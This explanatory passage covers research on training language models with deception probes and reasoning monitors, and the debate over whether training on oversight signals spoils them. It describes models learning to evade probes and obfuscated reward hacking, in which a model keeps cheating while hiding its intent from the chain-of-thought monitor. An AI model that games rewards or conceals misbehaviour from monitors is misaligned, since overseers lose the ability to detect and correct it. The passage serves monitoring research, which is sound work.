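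Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used deception probes to penalise models during reinforcement learning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* cites their work and that of Cundy and Gleave as evidence that such training can lead models to evade detection, depending on the detector, the algorithm and the regularisation.

Developers may use probes in training anyway to reduce costs. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad and colleagues turn probe scores into rewards for reducing and correcting hallucinations, and report that these are an efficient alternative to an external judge. However, even an efficient and useful reward can make the probe unreliable as a monitor of the model it trained. Developers who adopt the method would need to measure the probe's reliability separately.

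### Monitors of written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. Another model can check this text for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to pass a test without solving the problem. People can check it too, which they cannot easily do with activations.

Baker and colleagues (2025) added such a monitor to reinforcement learning and penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model's chain of thought changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. Researchers call the danger obfuscated reward hacking, in which a model keeps cheating but stops writing down its intention.

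Refitting may help monitors that read reasoning less than it helps probes. A new probe can find the same information if the activations have only shifted, but no monitor, however well trained, can tell cheating from honest work using reasoning that no longer differs between the two. The monitor would have to examine the model's actions or activations instead.

Removing the reasoning from a transcript can lower or raise a monitor's accuracy, depending on the monitor and the task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models detect reward hacking in transcripts from several public datasets. On one set of 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash had an AUROC of 0.977 with the full transcript, 0.950 without the reasoning and 0.645 with the reasoning alone. For the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, on a different set, removing the reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849, which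 suggests that the reasoning confused it.

*RH-Detect* also includes a reinforcement learning experiment, but it trains the detector, so it provides no evidence about what happens when a generator trains on a detector's scores. The detector reads fixed transcripts and estimates the probability p that each one contains reward hacking. Its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 for hacking and 0 otherwise.

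In separate experiments with supervised training, Quan and colleagues held out one source of transcripts at a time. Training raised the detector's AUROC on five of the six held-out sources but lowered it from 0.869 to 0.729 on the sixth. This drop occurred even though none of the models that produced the transcripts had been trained against these detectors.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning. This keeps a monitor that reads the reasoning closer to a held-out detector, but some optimization pressure against the monitor may remain. The same model writes the reasoning and the answer, so rewards for the answer can also change the reasoning. Developers may also change the training and try again when the monitor flags suspicious reasoning. This uses the monitor to select models, which usually harms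 its accuracy less than training on its scores but can still favour models whose misbehaviour it misses.

### The dispute over "the most forbidden technique"

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should not train models on signals that people need for oversight. If developers train a model until its monitor stops raising alarms, the absence of alarms is no longer good evidence that the model is behaving well. A Longterm Wiki summary of the post describes interpretability tools, which read a model's internals, as a scarce resource that developers should save for oversight. According to the summary, OpenAI and Anthropic have both adopted policies against strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought.

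Neel Nanda (2026) answers this view in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Nanda, who has worked on such methods, calls them a normal area of interpretability research. He does not know whether using them to train the most advanced models would do more good than harm. But he thinks they could plausibly be very helpful for safety, and that not doing the research to find out would be a clear mistake.

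The two positions are partly compatible, because Nanda defends research and Mowshowitz is mainly concerned about losing oversight. Spoiling a probe on a small experimental model does little harm, since nobody relies on the probe to monitor that model. It does much more harm on a model that people will use. Research can still make developers more likely to train such models with detectors, and Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their paper may alert developers to the advantages of training with lie detectors.

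The Zurich and Tübingen researchers present their results as evidence against the view that nobody should ever train on interpretability signals. Their experiments count against the claim that such training always destroys the signal. But they cover at most 50 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and their main tests of refit probes used other people's text, so Mowshowitz's advice to keep some tools for oversight still makes sense. A developer could train on some probes and reserve others for audits, although similar probes may share blind spots, as text detectors do.

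Nanda also sees little immediate risk or benefit, because it would be "such a massive pain" to adapt the highly optimised systems that train the most advanced models so that they use internals. A commenter asked whether developers could simply do this in post-training, the stage that turns a general language model into an assistant. Cundy and Gleave's method gives some support to this suggestion. Their probe only helps to label answers before preference training begins, so the training program never has to read activations.
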